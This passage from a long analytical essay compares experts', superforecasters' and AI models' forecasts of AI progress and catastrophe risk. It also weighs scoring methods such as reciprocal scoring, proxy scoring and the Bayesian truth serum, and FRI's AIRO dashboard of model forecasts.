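| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Neither group did well. If the four results are treated as yes-or-no questions, the experts had an average Brier score of 1.17 and the superforecasters 1.64. Someone who answered 50% every time would have gotten a better score, 0.5. The comparison is a little unfair, because that person would have done badly on the many questions where nothing happened. But it shows that the experts, though more accurate than the superforecasters, were also surprised by the results.

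If the four results were independent, the product of their ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. An observer who began undecided would then be more than 98% confident that the experts were the better guide to AI progress.

But the four results are far from independent. Suppose both groups had thought AI progress would be either fast or slow, with all four results certain if it was fast and impossible if it was slow. If the experts had given fast progress a 25% chance and the superforecasters 10%, the first result would favour the experts by 2.5 to 1. The other three would add no evidence, because they would follow from the first.

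A less rigid version gives each result an 80% chance if progress is fast and a 5% chance if it is slow. To produce the groups' average forecasts of 24.6% and 9.7%, the experts must have given fast progress about a 26% chance and the superforecasters about 6%. All four results together then favour the experts by about 4 to 1. This ratio is sensitive to the assumptions, and changing the 5% to 8% raises it to about 10 to 1. Both ratios are much closer to the roughly 2.8 to 1 from one typical result than to 65 to 1. The low end is more plausible because similar models built with similar methods produced all four results.

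An earlier test with other forecasters had a similar result. Between 2021 and 2023, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of scores on MATH and other benchmarks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that superforecasters from the company Hypermind underestimated progress the most, while Steinhardt's own predictions and those of the public forecasting site Metaculus were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress. This makes it less likely that the XPT result was due to who happened to take part. However, the evidence is only partly new, because the two tests share some of the same years and two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU.

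Forecasters haven't always underestimated AI progress. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Judged on those questions, a group that always expects rapid progress would have looked less accurate than it does now.

### What pace implies about danger

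The experts have a better record on the speed of AI progress, but estimating the risk of catastrophe also requires a view of what powerful AI would do. Leaving aside disasters caused by weaker systems, the probability of an AI catastrophe by a given date is the probability that powerful AI arrives by then, multiplied by the probability that, if it does, it causes a catastrophe by that date.

Suppose two people each give powerful AI a 50% chance of arriving this century. One thinks it would have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrived, and the other thinks 20%, so their overall estimates of catastrophe are 1% and 10%. After several years of rapid progress, both raise the chance of arrival to 90%. Their overall estimates become 1.8% and 18%, still a factor of ten apart.

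The XPT's participants behaved somewhat like this when FRI asked them to assume AGI by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of human extinction rose to 1%, compared with 6% for the AI experts. Those answers suggest that even if the record on benchmarks fully convinced the superforecasters that AGI was coming, they would raise their estimate only to about 1%.

Faster progress can also make AI more dangerous, because society has less time to prepare. LEAP's experts thought a catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress. Someone who agrees with them should worry more when progress beats expectations, but someone who thinks powerful AI will be easy to control has much less reason to.

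The superforecasters tend to start from how often something has happened before, and that habit led them to expect too little from AI. If it also produced their low estimates of catastrophe, its failure on benchmarks should count against those estimates too. This more general argument against them has some force, since no one has a record of past encounters with machines more capable than people. But the same habit would have worked well on most of the 38 questions, where predicting no change beat the typical participant. Forecasts of disaster also have a long record of failing, while scores on AI benchmarks had been rising for years before 2022. Someone who relied carefully on past trends could therefore have expected both high scores and no catastrophe.

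### Forecasts that events overtook

LEAP began in June 2025, and outcomes have already reached several of its forecasts. The best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 19% at the time of the first survey. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expected 75% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts gave a central forecast of 90% or more. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the score reached 94% by September 2026.

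The table compares this and other LEAP forecasts with what had happened by the autumn of 2026.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Experts 75% and public 50% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score, on difficult programming problems | Experts 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
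| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Experts 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5 at the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 8, 2026 |
| AI helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem | Experts 20.4% and superforecasters 20.5% by 2030 | OpenAI published a solution found with AI in September 2026, but official acceptance takes at least two years |

The coding forecast failed especially fast. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the experts' figure for 2030 just after they had finished answering. Todd gives an even higher score, 53% by the end of 2025. According to a reader's comment on FRI's post, the test has 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, solving three more would raise the score from 33% to 53%, so a single result can make progress look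 sudden. Even so, the experts had forecast a score of only 14% for a year later.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR's estimate of the length of software tasks the best model could complete was 1.5 hours when the institute opened its survey on April 20. The estimate roughly doubled before the survey closed on May 11.

These results show that LEAP's panellists mostly underestimated AI progress, but the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts were so close that the results hardly show which group was more accurate. Where the groups differed, the superforecasters were sometimes closer to the outcome. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat a benchmark of superforecasters' accuracy by 2028, while the median expert said 2030 and the public 2033. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines*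 (2026) notes that by July 2026 FRI judged that AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters on that test.

### A solved problem that may not count

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven of the most important open problems in mathematics for its Millennium Prizes. Mathematicians had solved only one when LEAP asked experts about them in 2025. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the experts' median estimates of the chance of AI solving one, or helping substantially to solve one, were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Respondents with high estimates often cited Google DeepMind's statement that it was close to solving one. Those with low estimates stressed how rarely anyone had succeeded, and one cited the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious.

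In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution, found with AI, to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for solving a problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

For LEAP's purposes, however, a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute accepts the solution. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that a qualifying outlet must publish the solution, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. This took about seven years for the one prize the institute has awarded. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster interviewed, spotted the two-year rule and put the probability at only 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80%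 for 2040.

The 2027 question will almost certainly resolve as "no", which would give Mayland a Brier score of 0.0008. Someone who gave 90% because they correctly foresaw that AI would solve a problem by then would score 1.62, close to the worst possible. These scores would correctly measure accuracy on the question as FRI wrote it, but they would be misleading about who understood AI. A "yes" by 2030 is still possible, but it wouldn't favour either group, because the experts said 20.4% and the superforecasters 20.5%.

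### Whether the extreme views did better

The clearest test of people with short timelines comes from a survey that AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, ran before and during the first weeks of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, analysed the forecasts of the survey's 421 participants. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. These views would be unusual among the AI researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed.

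The group's median forecasts of benchmark scores for the end of 2025 were mostly close. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. For RE-Bench, a test of machine learning research, the forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. The forecast was too high for one coding benchmark (88%, against a result of 80.9%) and too low for a cybersecurity test (62%, against a result of 82%).

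They did worse on effects outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risks to "high", which it did. They overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when about 0.6% did.

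So a group with views that many people would call extreme was fairly accurate about the following year, and some of its largest misses were underestimates. But within the group, those who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so the survey doesn't show that short timelines made people more accurate. Someone can expect high benchmark scores and still have a long timeline if they think benchmarks are a poor measure of useful ability. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away.

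*AI 2027* is a more specific test because it depicts AI taking over its own development and reaching superintelligence within a few years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and in July 2026 they raised this to about 75%. At that rate, a development the scenario placed a year ahead would take 16 months. They were grading their own work, and the result depends on how they combine the predictions. Averaging the individual predictions had already given 75% in February, but they considered that method worse.

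*AI 2027* was too cautious about revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic at about $65 billion for that month. It was still clearly a better forecast of the past 18 months than the LEAP experts' median on FrontierMath or coding. Its most contentious claims, about superintelligence and loss of control, concern a stage that AI hasn't reached.

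According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most over those 18 months, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters, for instance, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd suggests that what company leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. He agrees with the more cautious forecasters on one important point, that AI would have no large effect yet on GDP or employment.

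AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) appears to contradict Todd about the company leaders. Four of the five prominent public predictions it had settled by September 2026 were wrong, and the only correct one was about the Mathematical Olympiad medal. The wrong ones included Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and predictions from Anthropic's Dario Amodei on how much code AI would write and from OpenAI's Sam Altman on AI agents joining the workforce.

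Part of the conflict comes from how each scores a late arrival. Under a deadline test, someone who predicts an event for 2025 is wrong if it happens in 2027, while someone who predicted 2040 passes despite being 13 years off. Schuler and colleagues make a related complaint that forecasting research measures accuracy without fully accounting for time. For anyone deciding how soon to prepare for powerful AI, the size and direction of the error matter more than whether a deadline passed. But five claims that a website picked for being loud are too few to show how accurate the leaders are in general, and Todd's rule about their lateness is a rough impression.

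### Choosing winners afterwards

Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted AI's success in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt's success was striking, but a large enough crowd will always include someone who predicted an event correctly. If 200 commentators each predict a different event that has a 5% chance of happening, about ten will be right, and people will remember those ten.

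The same caution applies to the AI Digest survey. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists three of the group's staff among the top 41 of 413 forecasters, at 10th, 16th and 41st. Kokotajlo, in 41st place, had the hardest task because he answered before OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. He came eighth among the 138 people who answered that early. These are good results, but the three are colleagues who had all publicly committed to the view that AI would progress quickly, so all of them would probably have done badly if progress had slowed in 2025.

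A fair comparison would fix the groups and questions before the outcomes are known, count everyone in each group, and then test the apparent winners on new questions. FRI plans to examine what its most accurate LEAP panellists believe about other topics, and their lead will mean more if it lasts into another year.

Individuals can also protect themselves against hindsight. Before the year's results were in, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) chose two tasks in each of five areas, an easier one that AI had about an 80% chance of managing and a harder one with about a 20% chance. If those probabilities are right, AI should manage about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones. Success on all ten would show that the forecasts had underestimated AI, even though every easier prediction had come true.

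Todd's review has fewer of these protections because he chose which forecasts to discuss and had made some of them himself. He does report his own failures, and most of the forecasts he cites were on record in advance. The review is good evidence that people generally expected too little from AI between early 2025 and late 2026. It is weaker evidence for his ranking of the groups, because they often answered different questions and because experts and superforecasters were usually close on the LEAP questions they both answered.

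### What the 2030 questions could settle

The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on the dangers of superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

If Bostrom does so, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, more than twice as much as the Olympiad result did. If not, it will favour the superforecasters by 99 to 91, or about 1.09 to 1. An observer who began undecided would become 90% confident in the experts after a "yes", but only 52% confident in the superforecasters after a "no". Like the Millennium Prize question, this one also depends on something other than AI, namely Bostrom's willingness to make a statement.

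Other questions concern the first advanced AI system, US spending on computer research, labour force participation in rich countries and the software industry's share of the US economy. FRI will also be able to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years differ from everyone else in their views on existential risk. A clear pattern would be more informative than the near-zero correlations so far, because it would be based on longer-range forecasts.

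Questions about catastrophe itself will almost certainly not show which group is more accurate. The superforecasters gave an AI catastrophe by 2030 a 0.01% chance and the AI experts gave it 0.35%. If none happens, the likelihood ratio will favour the superforecasters by about 1.003 to 1. Even waiting until 2100 might not settle the question. If AGI arrives by 2070, the superforecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1% and the experts put it at 6%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by 99 to 94, or about 1.05 to 1.

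## Checks that need not wait for the outcome

Even someone willing to wait until 2100 couldn't use the outcome to reward honest forecasts of extinction. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, compares forecasts of global catastrophe with asking someone how likely their firm is to go bankrupt next quarter. If the firm can pay only if it survives, the person does best by answering 0%, whatever they believe. Likewise, a forecaster of extinction can collect a reward only if humanity survives, and in that case their Brier score is 2p², where p is the probability they gave to extinction. An honest answer of 10% would score 0.02, which is worse than the perfect score of 0 they would get by dishonestly answering 0%.

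Extinction is a problem for paid forecasts because the event itself would cancel the payment. Uncertain payment alone is not the problem, since an organiser who checks one question in ten, chosen at random, still gives people a reason to answer all ten honestly. A flat fee would remove the reason to lie, but it would give them no reason to spend a week on the question.

Researchers have tried two ways to check opinions without waiting for the outcome. In peer prediction, people predict how others will answer, and the organisers use those predictions to score or interpret people's own answers. The other way is to ask a third party with a track record on other questions. FRI has used AI models as the third party since September 2026.

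### Predicting the other team

For its long-run questions, the XPT used reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues describe in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). An organiser recruits people with good forecasting records, divides them into two independent teams, and asks each person to predict the other team's median forecast. As in the XPT, the closest predictions earn the most. Someone who expects the other team to research the question carefully does best by doing the same research and reporting what they find.

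The method can also reward people when they all make little effort. In an example from Karger and colleagues, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize only if all three agree. They could say zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and any of these answers wins if all three give it. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and they expect it to lead everyone to the same number, they have to do it too to win.

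That last expectation is reasonable for some questions. When Karger and colleagues asked two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters how US policies would affect deaths from COVID-19, the teams' medians were fairly similar. It is much less reasonable for AI risk, where the XPT's participants debated for months and still disagreed widely.

Reciprocal scoring also discourages people from using information that the other team lacks. Karger and colleagues reply that a large team will probably include someone else who has it. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But one person who knows something won't move the team's median without convincing many of the others. An AI company employee who has seen an unreleased model may not be allowed to tell them.

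In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people, who forecast things like oil prices and COVID-19 cases less than four weeks ahead. They randomly assigned people to three groups. The Brier group competed for prizes based on Brier scores, the reciprocal group competed to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the lottery group had prizes drawn by lottery. Median error on the main measure, where lower is better, was −0.53 for the Brier group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the lottery group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of forecasts, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group but clearly better than the lottery group.

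So people put in useful effort even when nobody scores them against the truth, at least on short-run questions. Lehmann points out that these participants were predicting the forecasts of superforecasters, whom they probably expected to be more accurate than themselves. But many of the XPT's AI experts had to predict the forecasts of people they thought were wrong. An expert who puts the risk at 20% and expects the superforecasters to say 1% should predict 1%, which doesn't reveal the expert's own view.

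### Scoring people against a stand-in for the truth

Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, start with people's own forecasts and score each one against a proxy, or stand-in, for the unknown outcome:

score = 1 − (y − θ)²

Here y is the person's forecast, θ is the proxy, and higher scores are better. The score encourages honesty as long as the proxy is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true probability on average. An unbiased proxy can still be wrong on individual questions.

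Witkowski and colleagues calculated the proxy by taking the mean of everyone's forecasts, m, and moving it away from 50% with the formula m² / (m² + (1 − m)²). A mean of 70% becomes 84%. This adjustment makes sense when each forecaster has only part of the evidence, because the average is then too cautious.

They tested the method on the Good Judgment Project's geopolitical forecasts, using 210 pairs of forecasters who had answered at least 60 of the same questions. They estimate that with 30 questions, proxy scores identified the better forecaster 73% of the time, compared with 82% for scores based on real outcomes. With fewer than five questions, proxy scores did slightly better than outcome-based scores, which depend more on luck in such small samples.

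That is impressive for a method that doesn't use outcomes, but it relies on the crowd being roughly right. A proxy score penalises every outlier, including those who turn out to be right. The crowd has been wrong about AI progress. Suppose the proxy for AI reaching gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad had been 5%, which lies between the forecasts of the XPT's two groups. Someone who said 5% would have gotten a perfect proxy score of 1, and someone who said 50% would have gotten 0.80. AI did reach that standard, so their scores against the actual outcome are 0.10 and 0.75.

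The adjustment to the mean causes another problem for small probabilities. If the mean forecast of an AI catastrophe is 5%, the formula turns it into about 0.3%, so a person who says 0.3% scores better than one who says 5%. With the unadjusted mean, the order reverses. The exponent of 2 worked well on geopolitical questions, but the right value depends on how much information forecasters share, and nobody knows what it should be for questions about catastrophe.

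### Answers that are more common than people expect

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, designed a score that doesn't favour the majority. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. Most of the reward depends on

log(actual share / average predicted share)

and a smaller part rewards accurate predictions. Suppose 40% of a group answer "yes" to a question and 60% answer "no", but everyone had predicted 25% and 75%. The people who said "yes" get log(40/25), or 0.47, and the people who said "no" get log(60/75), or −0.22.

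The score encourages honesty because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who holds a rare view usually thinks it is slightly more common than other people do, so they should expect it to turn out more common than the average prediction.

Prelec and two colleagues later used the same idea to choose between answers. Their rule picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted. As Overcoming Bias' *Surprising Popularity* notes, the organisers never need to find out the truth. In the example, the rule picks "yes", although most people said "no".

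To see why a minority could be right, suppose everyone first gives a claim a 43% chance of being true. They all know that supporting evidence will reach 40% of people if the claim is true and 10% if it is false. Under Bayes' rule, people who get the evidence become 75% confident and say "yes", while the others drop to 33% and say "no". Each person then predicts the share of "yes" answers by averaging 40% and 10%, weighted by how likely they think the claim is to be true or false. Those who say "yes" predict about 33%, and those who say "no" predict 20%.

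| The claim is | Share who say "yes" | Average prediction for "yes" | Surprisingly popular answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 40% | 25% | Yes |
| False | 10% | 21% | No |

The majority says "no" in both cases, but the surprisingly popular answer is correct in both. Every prediction is a mixture of 10% and 40%, so the average prediction must fall between them. If the actual share of "yes" answers is higher than that average, the claim is true.

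This works because everyone starts from the same beliefs and knows how common the evidence would be in each case. With AI risk, people disagree about both. Lehmann reports that respondents in similar studies often start from very different beliefs. If one person thinks that machines more capable than people would obviously be dangerous and another finds the idea absurd, we can't tell from their predictions about the group who has better evidence.

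A view can also be surprisingly popular simply because the people who hold it keep quiet. Suppose 40% of an AI company's staff put the risk of extinction above 10%, but most of them don't say so for fear of hurting their careers, and their colleagues guess that only 25% hold this view. The rule would pick the worried view. If the same colleagues had guessed 55% after reading a week of alarming headlines, the rule would pick the opposite view, even though nobody's opinion about the risk had changed.

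The method also needs answers that fall into categories, so an organiser would have to ask a question such as "Is the chance at least 5%?" and might get a different result with a cut-off of 10%. A coordinated group could also game the method by giving one answer while predicting that few others will give it.

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 peer prediction methods and concluded that organisations shouldn't adopt them yet because the evidence is sparse and weak. Most experiments on Prelec's method simply told people that honest answers would earn the most, without explaining the scoring. Telling people this does seem to make them more honest. In one experiment, people who had to hand over real money gave 44% of their earnings. People asked what they would give said 77%, but those who were also told that honesty would pay said 47%. Such results tell us more about how people react to the announcement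 than about whether the formula works. In an experiment with a different peer prediction method, people who played repeatedly soon coordinated on false answers that paid better, and they were less truthful than people who got a flat fee.

### Outliers who know they are outliers

Members' predictions of their group's opinions are probably more useful for understanding its outliers than for choosing the right answer. Suppose a group's median for an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 5%, and two members both say 40%. The first predicts that the median will be 6%, and the second predicts 35%. The first knows that most of the group disagrees and has had a chance to ask why. The second thinks 40% is a normal opinion, perhaps because their friends all say something similar. The second would therefore learn something important from seeing the real median, which the first had already predicted almost exactly.

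The same check works for low estimates. Someone who says 0.01% and expects everyone else to say 0.02% has also misjudged the group.

Knowing what others think doesn't make a dissenter right, since cranks often know that everyone disagrees with them. Published surveys are also easy to look up, so organisers should ask about new questions or groups whose answers aren't yet public. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) suggest also asking people to predict which explanations others will find insightful. A dissenter who can do that probably understands the other side's arguments, not just how many people accept them.

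FRI's 2023 report on the XPT forecasting tournament found that, among both experts and superforecasters, people who predicted others' forecasts more accurately tended to give lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

Some worried participants may therefore have resembled the person who predicted 35%. But part of the link could come from how errors are measured. Suppose everyone guesses a group's median by going halfway, in log-odds, from their own answer to the true median of 2%. A person at 30% would predict 8.6%, and a person at 0.1% would predict 0.45%. Both are wrong by a factor of a little over four, but the worried person's error is about four times as large in percentage points. A score based on percentage points would make worried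 people look like worse judges of the group even when everyone makes the same mistake.

Even if the link is real, it is weak evidence that the risk is low. It is based on how well participants understood one another, and the XPT found almost no relationship between short-run accuracy on questions about the world and estimates of risk.

### A share of a panel reported as a probability

One LEAP question, which caused problems in late 2025, described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked what percentage of LEAP's panellists would choose each one in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average for the rapid scenario was 23%. FRI's report first described this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match that scenario. Yarrow Bouchard, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the mistake, and the blogger titotal explained why the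 predicted share of panellists differs from the probability of the scenario.

Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. They expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. The average share they should expect is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

According to titotal, LEAP scores this question by squared error, so the expert's best answer is 36%. If it used absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two results, so 23% is not the best answer under either rule.

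The calculation can also go the other way. Experts with very different beliefs about AI could each answer 23%, depending on what they expect of the panel.

| Panel choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Panel choosing "rapid" if it isn't | Chance of rapid progress implied by an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

Someone whose answer is far from the average may therefore have an unusual view of the panel and an ordinary view of AI.

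Few panellists probably did this arithmetic. The question was three and a half pages long, and David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, said he had misread it. Nobody can now tell how many others made the same mistake, but if most did and gave their own probability of rapid progress, FRI's original description was closer to what they meant than the corrected one.

Ezra Karger of FRI defended the design. In 2030 people may disagree about which scenario came true, so FRI couldn't score forecasts of the scenarios directly, but it can count the panel's votes. Karger also thinks it useful to separate a person's own view from the group's, because a stubborn panellist who will call progress rapid no matter what happens can still predict accurately how everyone else will vote. He added that each of the report's main findings rests on several pieces of evidence, so the error had no large effect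 on them. FRI corrected the text to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario.

FRI has good reason to ask people to predict the panel's answer, since that prediction can be scored, but this doesn't justify leaving out the simpler question of what probability they would give themselves. FRI could ask for their own probability first and then for the prediction, as titotal recommends. Comparing the two answers would also show which outliers know they are outliers.

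Bouchard's separate objection, which better scoring wouldn't fix, was that even the slow scenario has household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030. People who expected less than that had no suitable option, and seeing such a scenario labelled "slow" may have raised their other answers.

### Asking AI models for a third opinion

On September 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of AI models' forecasts of catastrophe. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (FRI, 2026) lists the first four models: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. FRI chose the models that scored highest on an index of general ability, taking at most one from each family. Each model searches the web, reads sources and gives its probabilities with a short explanation.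 FRI publishes the median.

AIRO's median probabilities of an AI catastrophe, with the usual threshold of 10% of humanity killed, were 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. These are much closer to the 0.35%, 5% and 12% that the XPT's AI experts gave in 2022 than to the forecasts of LEAP's experts, who had given 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

The four models' median forecast for 2050 was 6%, but their forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so the middle two forecasts average 6%. Since neither exceeds 7.5%, neither can be below 4.5%. Three of the models are therefore between 4.5% and 7.5%, and Opus 5 looks like the outlier. It is also the only model close to LEAP's experts.

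The models' estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 was also higher than the experts', at 8.5% compared with 4.2%. This gap of 4.3 percentage points is only slightly larger than the four-point gap for AI alone, so most of the disagreement seems to be about AI.

Like LEAP's experts, the models forecast more danger if AI improves quickly. FRI asked each model to assume that the top score on the ability index in March 2027 would be at the 75th percentile of that model's own forecast. The models' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would raise 0.47% to about 0.67%.

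### How good AI forecasters are

The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with superforecasters on a benchmark called ForecastBench. Some of the benchmark's questions come from data series such as economic statistics and share prices, and others, called market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions.

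"Statistically indistinguishable" means only that the test found no clear difference. FRI last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024 and uses extrapolation to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts. The objection is fair, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and so has an interest in the result.

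Forecasters can also score well on the market questions by copying the current market price, which they receive with each question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August reliably beat that price, and 442 did worse. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. An AI system could therefore match superforecasters on these questions by repeating what a crowd of people already thinks.

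Live competitions avoid the problem of old human forecasts. In the Metaculus Cup, people and AI systems answer about 50 questions over a season, on subjects like elections and wars. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported in July that humans had finished first and second in the previous Cup and an AI system had finished third. Forecasters on Metaculus gave AI a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. AFP later reported that AI systems came first and second. Luck matters a lot with only about 50 questions, but the ForecastBench and Metaculus results together are good evidence that AI now matches top human forecasters on ordinary questions.

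AI systems' skill at forecasting ordinary questions may not carry over to whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2050. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) discusses several ways in which it might fail to. About a year earlier, FRI had found that AI systems did much worse on conditional questions, such as how a market would react if a certain party won an election. The experts Alexander spoke to expected steady improvement but thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on such questions. A forecast of catastrophe depends on a long chain of conditional questions, including how governments would respond if AI systems became very capable.

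Predicting AI progress is another weakness. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and OpenAI published its solution to one in September. If AIRO's models forecast too little progress, their estimates of the risk of catastrophe may be too low, because they give catastrophe a higher probability when progress is faster. But the models could also overestimate or underestimate how dangerous capable AI would be, and no resolved question tests that.

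FRI is trying to test conditional and causal forecasts with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can replay a game many times from the same point, change one decision and see how the results differ. A game is far simpler than the world, but the test could at least show whether forecasters who are good at ordinary questions are much worse at conditional and causal ones.

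### Whether the models count as independent

The forecasts from AIRO's models may derive from the views of the people they are compared with. The models learn from human writing, which includes arguments on both sides of the debate and many published estimates of the risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains that each model also chooses its own web searches and sources. The models could easily find the XPT's results, which might be why their forecasts are so close to those of the XPT's AI experts. They could also have reached similar numbers by their own reasoning, and we can't tell from the medians which explanation is right.

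People who write at length about AI catastrophe are more worried than most. A model that weights arguments by how much is written about them might therefore give a high estimate without judging any of them well. Training may push estimates up or down, since AI companies decide how their models talk about the dangers of AI and have a commercial interest in the subject. Still, the 2050 estimates from Anthropic's two models differ by at least a factor of three, so models from the same developer don't necessarily agree.

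Agreement between forecasters doesn't prove that they reached their answers independently. Astral Codex Ten asked two companies' AI systems for the chance that the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. Their estimates were 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5% to 10%. All three estimates may be sound, or they may all be based on the same history of failed vaccines.

FRI could test how far AIRO's models depend on human estimates by running them twice, once as usual and once with every published forecast of AI risk blocked from their searches. If the 6% for 2050 fell to 2%, the original figure came mostly from the forecasts the models had found. If it stayed at 6%, it might still come from their training data, so a stronger test would use models trained only on text from before the forecasts existed. FRI could also check how often the four models make the same mistakes on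 resolved questions. If they usually miss in the same direction, their median deserves little more weight than a single model's forecast.

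## What lies behind the disagreement

Suppose one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% and another puts it at 1%. Peer prediction could show whether each knows how unusual their estimate is, and an AI model could give a third estimate, but neither would explain why the two people disagree.

Two people who give different probabilities of an AI catastrophe may mean different things by "catastrophe". If the first counts any AI takeover and the second counts only human extinction, both might put the chance of takeover at 20% and of extinction at 1%. Neither would then be an outlier on the facts, and a shared definition would end the dispute. They may also have different information, perhaps because one of them has tested an unreleased model. Sharing it should bring their estimates closer, and the better-informed person may be the one who looked like an outlier. Or they may have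 the same evidence but different starting assumptions about how the world works, which statisticians call priors. One of them may also have reasoned badly. Differences in information, priors and reasoning can all lead people to expect different futures, and so make one of them an outlier on the facts, but a view is unreasonable only if it rests on bad reasoning.

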